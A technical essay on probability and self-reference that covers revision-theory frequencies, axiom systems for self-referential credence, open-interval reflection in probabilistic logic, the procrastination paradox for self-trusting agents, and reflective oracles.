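*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb 2019) interprets such a number as a "semantic probability", a measure of how often a sentence is true under revision, rather than as a degree of belief. It suggests that someone who knows the semantic probabilities should perhaps adopt them as credences. This is reasonable for λ, whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but adopting π's semantic probability as a credence makes π false.

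### Coins need possible worlds

The revision process holds the ordinary facts fixed, so if a coin landed heads, Heads is true at every stage and has probability 1. Frequencies therefore cannot represent the uncertainty of a reasoner who hasn't looked at the coin.

Campbell-Moore therefore gives a second rule, which uses the possible worlds of the previous section. At each world, the new probability of φ is the measure of the worlds where φ was true at the stage before. Heads gets probability 1/2 in the coin structure from stage 1 onwards, as it should. But the probability of π no longer converges. If it is 0 at both worlds, π is true at both, so its next probability is 1. That makes π false at both, so its probability returns to 0 and the cycle repeats.

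This rule has its own justification, based on accuracy. Suppose a reasoner scores credences by their squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and uses its current credences to determine which sentences about credences are true. Campbell-Moore proves that, for finite self-contained sets of sentences, the credences with the best expected score are exactly those that the revision rule gives next. Each step is therefore an improvement by the reasoner's own standard. If its credence in π is 0, the best credence is 1, and once it has moved to 1, the best credence is 0. The result makes revision look like rational reflection, but a reasoner who reflects in this way about π will always have a reason to revise again.

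### Why sequences continue past the finite stages

Some harmless sentences cannot become true in any finite number of stages. Let Σ be the claim, familiar from Kripke's rounds, that "0 = 0", "'0 = 0' is true" and all the later sentences in that series are true. If the first list is empty, then at every finite stage some sentences in the series are still false, so Σ is false there and has frequency 0. Yet Σ is not paradoxical, and Campbell-Moore and colleagues argue that its probability should approximate 1.

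The remedy is to add a stage ω after all the finite ones. Its list contains every sentence that entered the list at some finite stage and stayed on it. Σ is true at ω and at every stage after it.

Stage ω is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A simple fraction of infinitely many stages can't be taken, so Campbell-Moore restarts the count at ω. The probability of φ at stage ω + 5 is the fraction of the five stages from ω to ω + 4 at which φ was true. The probability of π is exactly 1/2 at ω, which makes π false there, so its probability drops to 0 at ω + 1 and then starts climbing back to 1/2.

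Stage ω has no stage immediately before it, so its probabilities need a separate rule. Gupta and Nuel Belnap's standard rule for truth carries over only values that have settled for good, which is too weak for probability. Starting from an empty list, "'0 = 0' is true" has the frequencies 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These never stop changing, so the standard rule would allow any value at ω, including 0.

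Campbell-Moore requires more, and her strongest criterion is that a limit stage must have every *closed* property that the stages before it all have from some point on. A property of probability assignments is closed if, whenever a series of assignments with that property converges, the assignment it converges to has it too. "φ has probability at least 0.99" is closed, but "φ has probability less than 1" is not, because the values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … are all less than 1 and converge to 1. In the example, φ's probability is at least 0.99 from some point on, and the same holds for 0.999 and every other bound below 1, so the limit stage must give φ probability 1.

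Besides fixing convergent values, the criterion requires stage ω to obey the laws of finitely additive probability, because those laws form a closed property and every stage from 1 onwards obeys them. For the same reason, the list at ω must contain exactly one of λ and "not λ", although the criterion doesn't determine which.

A stage that meets all these demands always exists. Any finite number of them are met together at some earlier stage, if we go far enough along the sequence. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, the space of assignments is *compact*, which means that a set of closed demands can all be met together if every finite subset of them can.

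### Infinitely many limit stages

The proof does not identify a particular stage, and usually there is no unique one to identify. Campbell-Moore's example is a sentence δ that is true when its own probability is below 0.4, false when it is above 0.6, and otherwise keeps its truth value from the previous stage. While δ is true, its frequency rises until it passes 0.6. Then δ becomes false, and its frequency falls below 0.4. Each swing takes about half as many stages as all the earlier ones together, so the swings never die out, but the change in frequency at each stage becomes arbitrarily small. The frequency therefore passes arbitrarily close to every value between 0.4 and 0.6 infinitely often. Campbell-Moore uses this to prove that infinitely many assignments qualify at every limit stage.

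A new choice must be made at ω and at every later limit stage. She therefore uses her criterion to test whether a given sequence counts as a revision sequence, not to build one. The conclusions to draw are those that hold in all the sequences that pass. For δ at stage ω, this gives a range from 0.4 to 0.6, similar to the ranges in the Kripke-style theory.

A designer could force a choice, for example by going through the sentences in order of their code numbers and giving each the lowest value the criterion still permits. This defines a unique assignment, but a different coding would give a different one, and it's hard to see why a reasoner's opinion of itself should depend on how somebody numbered its sentences.

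Campbell-Moore and colleagues instead take finite samples of stages from the whole transfinite sequence and measure the frequency of φ in each. They assign φ a value if its frequency is close to that value in enough of the samples. To get a value for every sentence, they need an ultrafilter, which specifies for each collection of samples whether it counts as enough. The probabilities still depend on which ultrafilter one uses.

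### A sentence and the claim that it is true

One principle does hold at all of the limit stages that the frequency rule allows. *Probabilistic Convention T* requires a sentence and the claim that it is true to have equal probability:

p(φ) = p(T(⌜φ⌝)).

Alfred Tarski's original Convention T instead required that φ hold if and only if φ is true, which leads to a contradiction when φ is λ. The probabilistic version only forces p(λ) to be 1/2, because λ is equivalent to ¬T(⌜λ⌝) and so p(λ) = 1 − p(T(⌜λ⌝)) = 1 − p(λ).

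Frequencies obey the principle because T(⌜φ⌝) is true at a stage exactly if φ was true at the stage before. Over n stages, the number of stages at which T(⌜φ⌝) is true therefore differs from the number at which φ is true by at most 1. Their frequencies differ by at most 1/n, and at the limit they are equal.

The possible-worlds rule doesn't take the history of the sequence into account, and Convention T fails under it. In a structure with one world, λ has probability 1 whenever T(⌜λ⌝) has probability 0, and vice versa. Under Campbell-Moore's strongest criterion, the two probabilities remain opposite at the limit. She shows that *Banach limits* can restore Convention T. These extend the usual notion of a limit to sequences that don't converge, and their value doesn't change when a sequence is shifted by one stage. The Banach limit of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is 1/2. She prefers not to use them,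 because one would then have to impose the laws of probability separately at limit stages instead of getting them from the criterion.

### The price is countable additivity

Leitgeb proved that Convention T is consistent with the laws of probability in a language that contains its own truth predicate, provided that the laws include only finite additivity, which constrains the probabilities of sentences built with "or" and "and". Countable additivity, which the Kripke-style ranges can satisfy, also constrains sentences with "every". It requires the probability that every number has property F to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0, 1, … and n all have it.

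In 1985, Vann McGee constructed a sentence that shows what goes wrong. Let γ be equivalent to the denial that all of the following are true: T(⌜γ⌝), "T(⌜γ⌝) is true", "'T(⌜γ⌝) is true' is true", and so on.

1. Suppose γ is false at some stage after stage 0. Then every sentence in the series is true there.
2. Since "is true" reports on the stage before, γ was true at that stage, and so was every sentence in the series.
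3. But if every sentence in the series was true at that stage, γ was false at it, which contradicts step 2.
4. So γ is true at every finite stage from 1 onwards. T(⌜γ⌝) is then true from stage 2, the next sentence from stage 3, and so on.

Each of these frequencies tends to 1, so at stage ω the reasoner is certain of each sentence in the series. It is also certain of γ, and therefore that some sentence in the series is not true. This violates countable additivity, which would require it to be certain that they are all true. Moreover, γ is false at stage ω, because the list there includes the whole series.

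A bookmaker would need to sell infinitely many bets to exploit this problem, because the credences are finitely additive. But the problem impairs the reasoner's ability to generalise about itself. The reasoner expects to be right at each step and also expects to be wrong at some step, and it can never identify that step, however many it checks.

### Two classical axiom systems

Cieśliński and colleagues treat the same subject axiomatically, without stages or a truth predicate. Their first system, RKf, came up in the discussion of introspection. Besides arithmetic and a theory of the rational numbers, it contains the following principles.

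- Every sentence's probability lies between 0 and 1.
- A sentence without the probability predicate has probability 1 exactly if it is true.
- p(¬φ) = 1 − p(φ), and p(φ or ψ) = p(φ) + p(ψ) − p(φ and ψ).
- "φ or ψ" is at least as probable as φ and as ψ.
- From a proof of φ, one may infer that φ has probability 1.

The second of these makes the reasoner certain of every truth of arithmetic, which no program could be. The last also applies to sentences about probability.

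A reasoner equipped with RKf can prove general facts about its own credences. For example, it can prove that if it is certain that φ implies ψ, then it gives ψ at least as much credence as φ, and that its credence in π and its credence that "π has probability at least 1/2" add up to 1. But it cannot prove any particular value for its credence in π. If it proved a value of at least 1/2, it would have refuted π, and would have to give π probability 0. If it proved a lower value, it would have proved π, and would have to give π probability 1. Either result would make RKf inconsistent, and Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf is consistent.

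RKf cannot include the axiom that whoever is certain of φ is certain of being certain of φ, or the axiom that whoever is less than certain of φ is certain of being less than certain. A reasoner may consistently hold the converse of the first axiom, that if it is certain of being certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. The paper compares these results with Timothy Williamson's view, which he reached on quite different grounds, that we do not always have access to our own mental states.

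Their second system, RKσ, has the real numbers as background and adds countable additivity. McGee's argument applies to it directly, using a version of γ with "has probability 1" in place of "is true". If γ were false, every sentence in the series would hold, so each would have probability 1, and by countable additivity the claim that they all hold would have probability 1 too. That claim is equivalent to "not γ", but the first sentence in the series gives γ probability 1. So RKσ proves γ. By the inference rule it then also proves every sentence in the series, one after another, although γ denies that they all hold. There is no contradiction, because no single proof covers the whole series. But RKσ cannot be a correct theory of the ordinary whole numbers, and a reasoner that used it would prove that a counterexample exists while being able to rule out each candidate. Cieśliński and colleagues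 recommend the finitely additive system as the background for further work, and this result seems a good reason to agree.

### Which part a designer could run

The finite stages of the frequency rule are an algorithm for π, η and δ. Each verdict depends only on the sentence's own record, so a program needs little more than two counters. After a thousand stages, its figure for π is within 0.001 of the limit. This program always returns a number, whereas the one that runs Kripke's rounds can return "not settled yet".

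A frequency computed over finitely many stages is hard to interpret. δ's frequency has no limit, so a program that stops after a million stages will report whatever point of the swing it has reached. Even when a limit exists, a program may be unable to compute it. A sentence can identify its own stage, because from an empty list stage n is the first at which the n-fold "is true" holds of "0 = 0". So there is a sentence that is true at stage n exactly if some given computer program is still running after n steps. Its frequency tends to 1 if the program never halts and to 0 if it does. Limits like this one are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to them but can't in general tell how close an estimate is. For sentences that can't be stated without quantifying over all numbers, no program can in general compute even stage 0, just as none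 can compute Kripke's first round.

Each finite stage n averages over finitely many classical interpretations of the ordinary whole numbers, so it obeys countable additivity exactly, and it obeys Convention T to within 1/n. The limit obeys Convention T exactly but loses countable additivity. If the sequence starts from an empty list, "0 = 0" has always been true at one more stage than "'0 = 0' is true", so the general statement of Convention T is false at every finite stage after 0 and has frequency 0. At ω, the reasoner therefore obeys Convention T exactly but is certain that it doesn't, though it is also certain of obeying it to within one part in a million.

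The frequencies are a poor guide to choice. A system that values a dollar ticket on π at its current frequency will pay 50 cents at stages where π is false and slightly less where π is true, so it roughly breaks even over a long run of stages. But if it has to buy just once, at 50 cents, and its credence stays the same, the ticket is worthless. The frequencies also don't help the agent with the two banknotes. If it takes the ten at every stage, taking the five has frequency 0, so conditioning on taking the five still means dividing by zero.

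Treating Alice's predicament as a sentence like π turns it into a process. If she revises by frequency, her boss refuses to promote her when he reads a credence of exactly 1/2 and promotes her when he reads 3/7, so the outcome depends on when he looks. Her credence is right on average but wrong by about 1/2 each time. (Averaging can also be used for a different purpose, to find a forecast that a predictor's reaction does not upset.) The yoga student keeps whatever opinion she started with.

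The transfinite stages are useful only for claims such as Σ, which come out wrong at every finite stage. Such claims matter to a self-model, because "everything I will go on to prove is true" is one of them. No program can compute every stage up to ω, but it can reason from axioms that hold at ω. RKf is not enough, since under the possible-worlds rule each of its theorems already holds from some finite stage on. Building on Leitgeb's axioms, Campbell-Moore gives a stronger set for the limit stages of the frequency rule. It includes the axiom that everything a certain weaker system proves is true. A program that uses this set can prove Σ in a few lines, and can prove in a few more that γ and every sentence in McGee's series have probability 1.

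## Near-certainty about one's own credences

Under the frequency rule of revision theory, a reasoner would be sure that its credence in π is very close to 1/2 without knowing whether it is above or below 1/2. This pattern is a by-product of the rule, but in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász turned it into a general principle. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* proves that a single coherent credence function can satisfy the principle for every sentence of its language.

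They wanted the result for AI. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes the problem of how an AI system could trust a successor or a rewritten version of itself. A mathematical system can only prove that weaker systems are sound. If an AI system builds only successors whose reasoning it can prove sound, each generation has to use weaker mathematics than the one before. Christiano proposed using probabilities where proofs are unavailable. He brought the idea to a workshop, where he and his co-authors showed that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that seemed to work.

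MIRI's draft of the paper objects that a Kripke-style language has no predicate for being undefined. It adds that, for anyone interested in self-reference, a great many useful properties become undefined, not only the paradoxical sentences.

### Open intervals

We start with a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic or standard set theory, whose language does not mention probability. We then add a symbol P, so that P(⌜φ⌝) stands for a number. As before, p is the function that gives the reasoner's actual credences. P occurs inside sentences, so the reasoner can have beliefs about it, and we want to know how closely those beliefs can match p.

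*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains coherence through a random process that goes through all the sentences in order. Whenever the theory built so far neither proves nor disproves a sentence, the process adds either the sentence or its negation, each with the probability p gives it conditional on that theory. For a coherent p, p(φ) is the chance that the finished theory contains φ. A coherent reasoner is in effect uncertain which complete theory is true, and each candidate theory contains its own claims about P.

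The natural requirement would be that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < p(φ) < b if and only if p(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent function meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If p(G) < 1, the requirement makes the reasoner certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. This is equivalent to G, so p(G) = 1, a contradiction. If p(G) = 1, the reasoner is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and the right-to-left half of the requirement then gives p(G) < 1, again a contradiction.

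*Open-interval reflection* keeps only the left-to-right half:

if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Most of the other half still holds. If p(φ) is less than a, the reasoner is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is less than a, so it gives probability 0 to the claim that P(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b inclusive. The same is true if p(φ) is greater than b. So whenever the reasoner gives such a claim positive probability, the claim is true of p. A coherent reasoner can't satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every such claim, as one reader of the announcement worried, because many of these claims exclude one another.

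### One half, give or take nothing measurable

Since p gives every sentence a single number, π is equivalent to P(⌜π⌝) < 1/2.

1. Suppose p(π) is above 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that P(⌜π⌝) is above 1/2, so it is certain that π is false, and p(π) = 0.
2. Suppose p(π) is below 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that P(⌜π⌝) is below 1/2, which is what π claims, so p(π) = 1.
3. Both suppositions contradict themselves, so p(π) = 1/2.

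A credence of 1/2 in π avoids contradiction because the principle applies only to open intervals. The reasoner is certain that its credence in π is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower open interval around 1/2. But an open interval that ends at 1/2 doesn't contain 1/2, so the principle doesn't make the reasoner certain whether its credence is below 1/2. Its probability that the credence is below 1/2 is its probability for π, which is 1/2. In Yudkowsky's example, where the threshold is 30%, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30% and thinks there is a 30% chance that its credence is slightly under 30%.

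In the discussion of the announcement, one of the paper's authors said he would have liked to allow exact statements too. But he thought the loss was modest, because as a programmer he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers.

Under this principle, as under full introspection, any credence above 1/2 in the self-supporting sentence η must be 1, and any credence below 1/2 must be 0. But a credence of exactly 1/2 is now possible too, so the yoga student has a third option, though still no reason to choose it.

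### The fixed-point argument

Suppose that whenever one of p's credences lies in an open interval, a reasoner q is certain that it does. If p(π) is below 1/2, then q is certain that P(⌜π⌝) < 1/2, so q(π) = 1. If p(π) is above 1/2, then q(π) = 0. If p(π) is exactly 1/2, q(π) can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph of q(π) against p(π) therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom. The vertical part crosses the diagonal at 1/2, where the two credences are equal. Under full introspection, if p(π) were exactly 1/2, q would know that it was not below 1/2, so q(π) would have to be 0. The graph would then have no vertical part and would jump over the diagonal without touching it.

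The proof does the same for all sentences at once.

1. Let A be the set of coherent functions that give every sentence of T probability 1. Each is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each sentence. A is not empty, because T has a model. It is convex, since a weighted average of two coherent functions is coherent, and it is compact.
2. For each p in A, let Rₚ contain every sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b that is true of p. Let f(p) be the set of functions in A that give every sentence in Rₚ probability 1.
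3. f(p) is never empty. T says nothing about P, so we can take a model of T and interpret P as p, and a function that is certain of everything true in that model belongs to f(p). f(p) is also convex.
4. f has a *closed graph*. This means that if functions p₁, p₂, … converge to p, and functions q₁, q₂, … taken from f(p₁), f(p₂), … converge to q, then q belongs to f(p). To see this, suppose a < p(φ) < b. Because the interval is open, pₙ(φ) also lies inside it from some n on, so qₙ is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) does, and so is q.
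5. *Kakutani's fixed-point theorem* says that under these conditions some p belongs to its own f(p). This p is certain of every true open-interval claim about itself.

Full introspection fails at step 4. The numbers 1/2 − 1/n are all below 1/2, but their limit is 1/2. A reasoner that tracked each number exactly would be certain, for every n, that the number is below 1/2. That certainty would carry over to the limit, where the claim is false.

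### Approaching such a function

The proof shows that a reflective function exists, but gives no way to find one. Applying f repeatedly doesn't help, because p(π) would alternate between 0 and 1 as it does under revision. In fact, no program can compute any coherent function that is certain of Peano arithmetic, reflective or not. If one could, we could run it on each sentence until its margin of error excluded either 0 or 1. This would sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. Christiano later proposed a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2014), but it relaxes the requirement of logical consistency.

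A reflective function can, however, be limit-computable. By December 2015, Sam Eisenstat and a co-author had constructed one, described in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. It also doesn't need a special symbol P. A formula in T's own language defines the function, so when it assigns probabilities to claims about itself, those are claims about what the formula yields.

This raises a difficulty at step 3. T may prove something about its own formulas that is incompatible with interpreting the formula as some given p, in which case f(p) is empty. Eisenstat and his co-author solve this with a definition that starts by searching for a proof in T that rules out some finite list of output values. If the search finds one, the function outputs values that fit the list, so T has proved something false. T could verify this too and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it cannot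 rule out any finite list of outputs, and Kakutani's theorem applies again.

The rest of the definition builds a complete theory of some coherent, reflective function, one sentence at a time, and takes the values from that theory. A machine that could look up whether any given program halts could carry out this procedure, and an ordinary program can approach in the limit whatever such a machine computes.

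The device resembles a rule for agents that search for proofs about their own actions. Under that rule, an agent that finds a proof that it won't take an option immediately takes that option. The device leaves T able to prove almost nothing specific about the function, which is a drawback because a designer would want a system to be able to reason about the particular credences it runs on. A commenter on the post thought this loss unimportant, since a reasoner without dogmatic false beliefs about itself could learn specific facts about its credences by observation.

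### A true description that gets probability zero

As shown earlier, a reflective function must give G probability 1. Since G means that the reasoner's credence in G is less than 1, the reasoner is certain of this. By reflection, it is also certain that the credence is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other rational number less than 1. So it is certain that the shortfall is at least 1/n for some whole number n, yet for each particular n it is certain that the shortfall is less than 1/n. This is the same failure of countable additivity that McGee's sentence produced in the revision theory. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states that, as a result, every coherent, reflective function gives probability 0 to the theories that describe the ordinary whole numbers correctly.

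G also prevents the reasoner from trusting the principle it follows. Let C be the claim that P is coherent and obeys open-interval reflection. By the same argument, C implies that P(⌜G⌝) is 1, and therefore that G is false. But the reasoner is certain of G, so it must give C probability 0.

The 2013 paper had shown only that a reflective reasoner cannot be certain that it is reflective. Probability 0 is much worse, because a reasoner cannot condition on a statement to which it gives probability 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, which proves a result of this kind, explains that researchers had hoped for a reasoner that gave its own reflection principle some positive probability, however small, and could then learn to trust it by conditioning on it. If T is strong enough to formalize the construction of Eisenstat's function, T proves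 that the function is reflective provided T is consistent. The function must then give probability 0 to the consistency of T, which is especially strange because it gives probability 1 to every sentence in T.

The reasoner can keep some self-trust if we allow a margin of error and consider one sentence at a time. For any particular φ, a, b and positive ε, the reasoner is certain that if its credence in φ lies strictly between a and b, then it is more than 1 − ε sure that the credence lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε. A single statement covering all sentences would be more useful. One participant in the discussion of the impossibility result recalled that Christiano had proved this impossible for small enough ε, but did not remember the proof.

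### Being right about oneself on average

*Expectation reflection* is a weaker condition. It requires a reasoner's expected value for its own credence to equal that credence. The reasoner can be quite unsure what the credence is, as long as its overestimates and underestimates balance.

For π, this permits odd states of mind. A reasoner could have credence 0.6 in π while giving probability 0.6 to that credence being 0.4 and probability 0.4 to it being 0.9. The weighted average is 0.6, as required, and π is true only in the first case, which has probability 0.6. By itself, the principle allows any credence in π from 1/3 up to, but not including, 2/3.

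In return, a reasoner can obey expectation reflection and be certain that it does. The difference shows up when we try to adapt the Kakutani argument by requiring each function in f(p) to give a high probability to P's being reflective whenever p is close to reflective. This is impossible for open intervals, because a function that gives probability 1 to P's being exactly p must also give probability 1 to P's not being reflective when p is not. For expectations, the function only has to match p on average, so it can give most of its probability to P's behaving like a reflective function near p and the small remainder to P's deviating a long way in the opposite direction, which keeps the average at p. As p gets closer to being reflective, the remainder can shrink to zero. At a fixed point, the function is reflective and gives probability 1 to P's being reflective. The proof dates from December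 2015 and came with a warning that nobody had vetted it.

Philosophers have long debated a similar principle, usually called Reflection, which says that someone's present credences should match their estimates of their future ones. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates it can be sold a set of bets that is sure to lose, and critics reply that this argument assumes introspection. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, conclude that the dispute depends on whether agents who are unsure of their own credences are still known to act on them reliably. A designer may be able to guarantee such reliability for a program, even if nobody can for a person.

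### The button that nobody presses

An AI system that obeys open-interval reflection could predict any particular credence of a successor that runs on the same p almost exactly, but it could not accept the general claim that the successor's credences are coherent and reflective. Checking credences one at a time helps little if the successor is much more capable and will consider questions that the present system has never considered. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this case in *Vingean Reflection*, where a system must reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

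Too much trust is also dangerous. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent can put off an important task forever because it reasons incorrectly about its later versions. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that the paradox also arises in Christiano's logic.

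For example, suppose someone has to press a button at least once, on any day. A new agent takes over each day, and all the agents share the same reflective credences p. Each agent would rather leave the job to a later one, so it presses the button only if its credence that some later agent will press it is below 99%. All the agents are certain that every agent follows this rule.

1. Suppose that on some day n the credence that a later agent will press the button is below 99%.
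2. Fewer agents come after day n + 1 than after day n, so the corresponding credence for day n + 1 is also below 99%.
3. By open-interval reflection, the agents are certain that it is below 99%. They are therefore certain that the agent on day n + 1 will press the button.
4. That agent comes after day n, so the credence for day n is 1, which contradicts step 1.

So every day the agent is at least 99% confident that somebody will press the button later, and nobody ever does. Their experience never refutes this, since the button may still be pressed tomorrow. The argument does not carry over directly to expectation reflection, because step 3 requires the agents to be certain of a particular credence, not just right about it on average, so it leaves open whether agents with expectation reflection would press the button.

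### Acting on the credences

The agent with the two banknotes could not condition on the option it was certain not to take. Open-interval reflection at first seems to help. Although p gives that option probability 0, the agent is certain only that P gives it a probability smaller than every positive rational. The agent can suppose that this probability is positive but infinitesimal, and then conditioning on the option makes sense.

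An agent's probabilities conditional on an action it never takes can be almost anything. A participant in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example using a sentence that says its own probability is below 0.1. A reflective reasoner gives this sentence probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 dollars if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays 5 dollars either way, so A should be worth about 9 dollars. Yet it appears that the agent can take B even if its probability function is coherent and reflective, because the sentence may be more than 50% probable conditional on taking A, which would make A worth less than 5 dollars. Another participant, who had run into similar problems, explained that the reflection principle need not hold conditional on an action the agent does not take. Requiring it to hold there would not help, since an agent that takes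 B because B is better would have to imagine itself taking A while knowing that A is worse.

Alice's case turns out better than under Kripke's construction. We can add her boss's rule to the theory as a premise about P. The existence proof still works, because whatever credences Alice has, some possible outcome fits the rule. (We have to check this for each new premise, since some premises about P are incompatible with most credence functions.) Alice then has credence 1/2 in her promotion and can believe the truth about her boss. He promotes only people whose credence is below 1/2, so if he reads hers exactly, she doesn't get the job. She is certain that her credence is within a millionth of the threshold, but she can't infer from this what he will decide.

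### Two ways to weaken introspection

Campbell-Moore's repair of introspection uses a truth predicate to demand certainty only where the claim about the credence, or its negation, is true in the fixed point. This leaves introspection intact for ordinary sentences, so a reasoner whose credence in Heads is 1/2 is certain that it is at least 1/2. Open-interval reflection weakens introspection even for Heads, which has nothing to do with self-reference, by requiring only that the reasoner be certain that its credence lies in each open interval around 1/2. However, it gives π a single number, while Campbell-Moore's repair gives it a range from 0 to 1.

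A designer could state either principle, but they are not equally easy to check. To test open-interval reflection, a tester chooses a sentence φ and an interval, then looks up the system's credence in φ and its credence that the first credence lies in the interval. The principle is violated if the first credence lies strictly inside the interval and the second is below 1. If the credences are computable, the tester can detect any such violation in finitely many steps, because close enough approximations establish both facts. No finite test can show that there are no violations. Computable credences also can't be fully coherent over arithmetic, so a system that passes these tests may only approximate the function in the theorem. If the function is only limit-computable, even an apparent violation may disappear when the program revises its guesses.

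Testing Campbell-Moore's principle requires knowing whether the fixed point settles the claim about the credence. A program that runs the rounds can confirm this for some claims, but no program can confirm it for every claim that the fixed point settles, because such a program would have to recognise every truth of arithmetic. Her principle has the advantage when the reasoner itself has to use it, because it is a sentence of the reasoner's own language and can serve as an axiom. A reasoner that obeys open-interval reflection can also write down the principle it obeys, but would give that sentence probability 0.

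## Reflective oracles: a fixed point that an agent can consult

Open-interval reflection describes credences that a reasoner could have, but gives a program no way to look them up. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that a program can consult as it runs, and that answers questions about programs instead of sentences. A program can ask whether the probability that some program will produce some output is above a given threshold, and then continue with the answer. The program it asks about may consult the same oracle, and may even be the program that is asking. Like open-interval reflection, the definition avoids contradiction by leaving open what happens when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

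### Queries and permitted replies

The programs can toss coins, so each has some probability of producing each output. For now, the only outputs are 0 and 1. A query consists of a program T, a history x that T receives as input, and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. Roughly, the question is whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, and some answers may be random. Repeating a query produces an independent answer. The probability of the answer 1 for each query therefore describes an oracle completely.

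Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the reply is 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the reply is 0.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with this same oracle, so the definition is circular, and a proof is needed to show that some oracle satisfies it. If T is certain to halt, its two output probabilities add up to 1, so the second condition applies exactly when T outputs 1 with probability less than p. That leaves only the case where the probability equals p, and there the conditions permit any reply, including a random one.

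T may also run forever. Suppose it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and never halts with probability 0.2. The reply must be 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Leike and colleagues allow any replies in between. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) instead require a single cutoff, somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle replies 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it, and only a query exactly at the cutoff can get a random reply. The cutoff in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so we can call it T's *completed* probability of outputting 1. If T is certain to halt, the cutoff is its actual probability of outputting 1.

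### The program that does the opposite

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. So we can write a program C that queries the oracle about whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the reply is 1 (yes) and 1 if the reply is 0 (no).

Let r be the probability that the oracle replies 1 to this query. Then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

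1. Suppose 1 − r is above 1/2. The reply must then be 1, so r = 1 and C never outputs 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose 1 − r is below 1/2. The reply must then be 0, so r = 0 and C always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r = 1/2, and therefore r = 1/2.

Every reflective oracle has to answer this query as if by tossing a fair coin. C is the counterpart of π among programs, but its 1/2 is easier to interpret. We can run C many times, and about half of the runs output 1, whereas π is a single sentence, and it is hard to say what a credence of 1/2 in it is about. Other thresholds work similarly. If a program queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 0.3 and outputs the opposite of the reply, it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle replies 1 with probability 0.7.

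### Finding a probability by halving

A program can find any completed probability by binary search. It first queries the oracle with the threshold 1/2. If the reply is 1, the completed probability is at least 1/2, and the next query uses 3/4. If the reply is 0, the next query uses 1/4. Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries locate the probability to within a millionth. The searching program never runs the other program, so two programs can find each other's completed probabilities without looping forever.

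The search works even for C, although the first reply is random. If that reply is 1, the search goes on to 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, which are all too high, so the interval shrinks towards 1/2 from above. If the first reply is 0, it shrinks towards 1/2 from below. Either way, the search converges on the right number but never establishes that it is exactly 1/2. A reasoner with open-interval reflection has the same near-certainty about π.

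A program D could try to use the search to contradict its own completed probability. It would search for that probability until the interval lies entirely on one side of 1/2, and then output whichever value the search has shown to be less likely. If the completed probability were above 1/2, the search would eventually show this and D would be certain to output 0, which would make the completed probability 0. A value below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. So D's completed probability is 1/2, its search never ends, and it never outputs anything. The freedom that the definition allows for non-halting programs prevents a paradox here. But a program that queries the oracle about D will find a probability of 1/2 for an output that D never produces.

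### Existence without computability

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, as does the proof for open-interval reflection. Wyeth and colleagues give a version that covers programs with more than two outputs. In the two-output case, the proof starts from an arbitrary guess at the reply probability for every query and the output probability for every program at every point in its run, and then revises that guess.

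1. The new reply to a query is 1 if the threshold is below the guessed output probability, and 0 if it is above. If they are equal, any reply probability is allowed.
2. The new output probability comes from looking one step ahead in the program's run. If the program outputs 1 at the next step, the new probability is 1. If it tosses a coin, the new probability is the average of the guesses for the two points it might reach. If it consults the oracle, the new probability is again an average, weighted by the guessed reply probability.

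Step 1 allows any reply when the two are equal, so the rule has the closed graph and the convex sets of values that the theorem requires. Therefore, some guess is one of its own permitted revisions, and that guess's replies form a reflective oracle.

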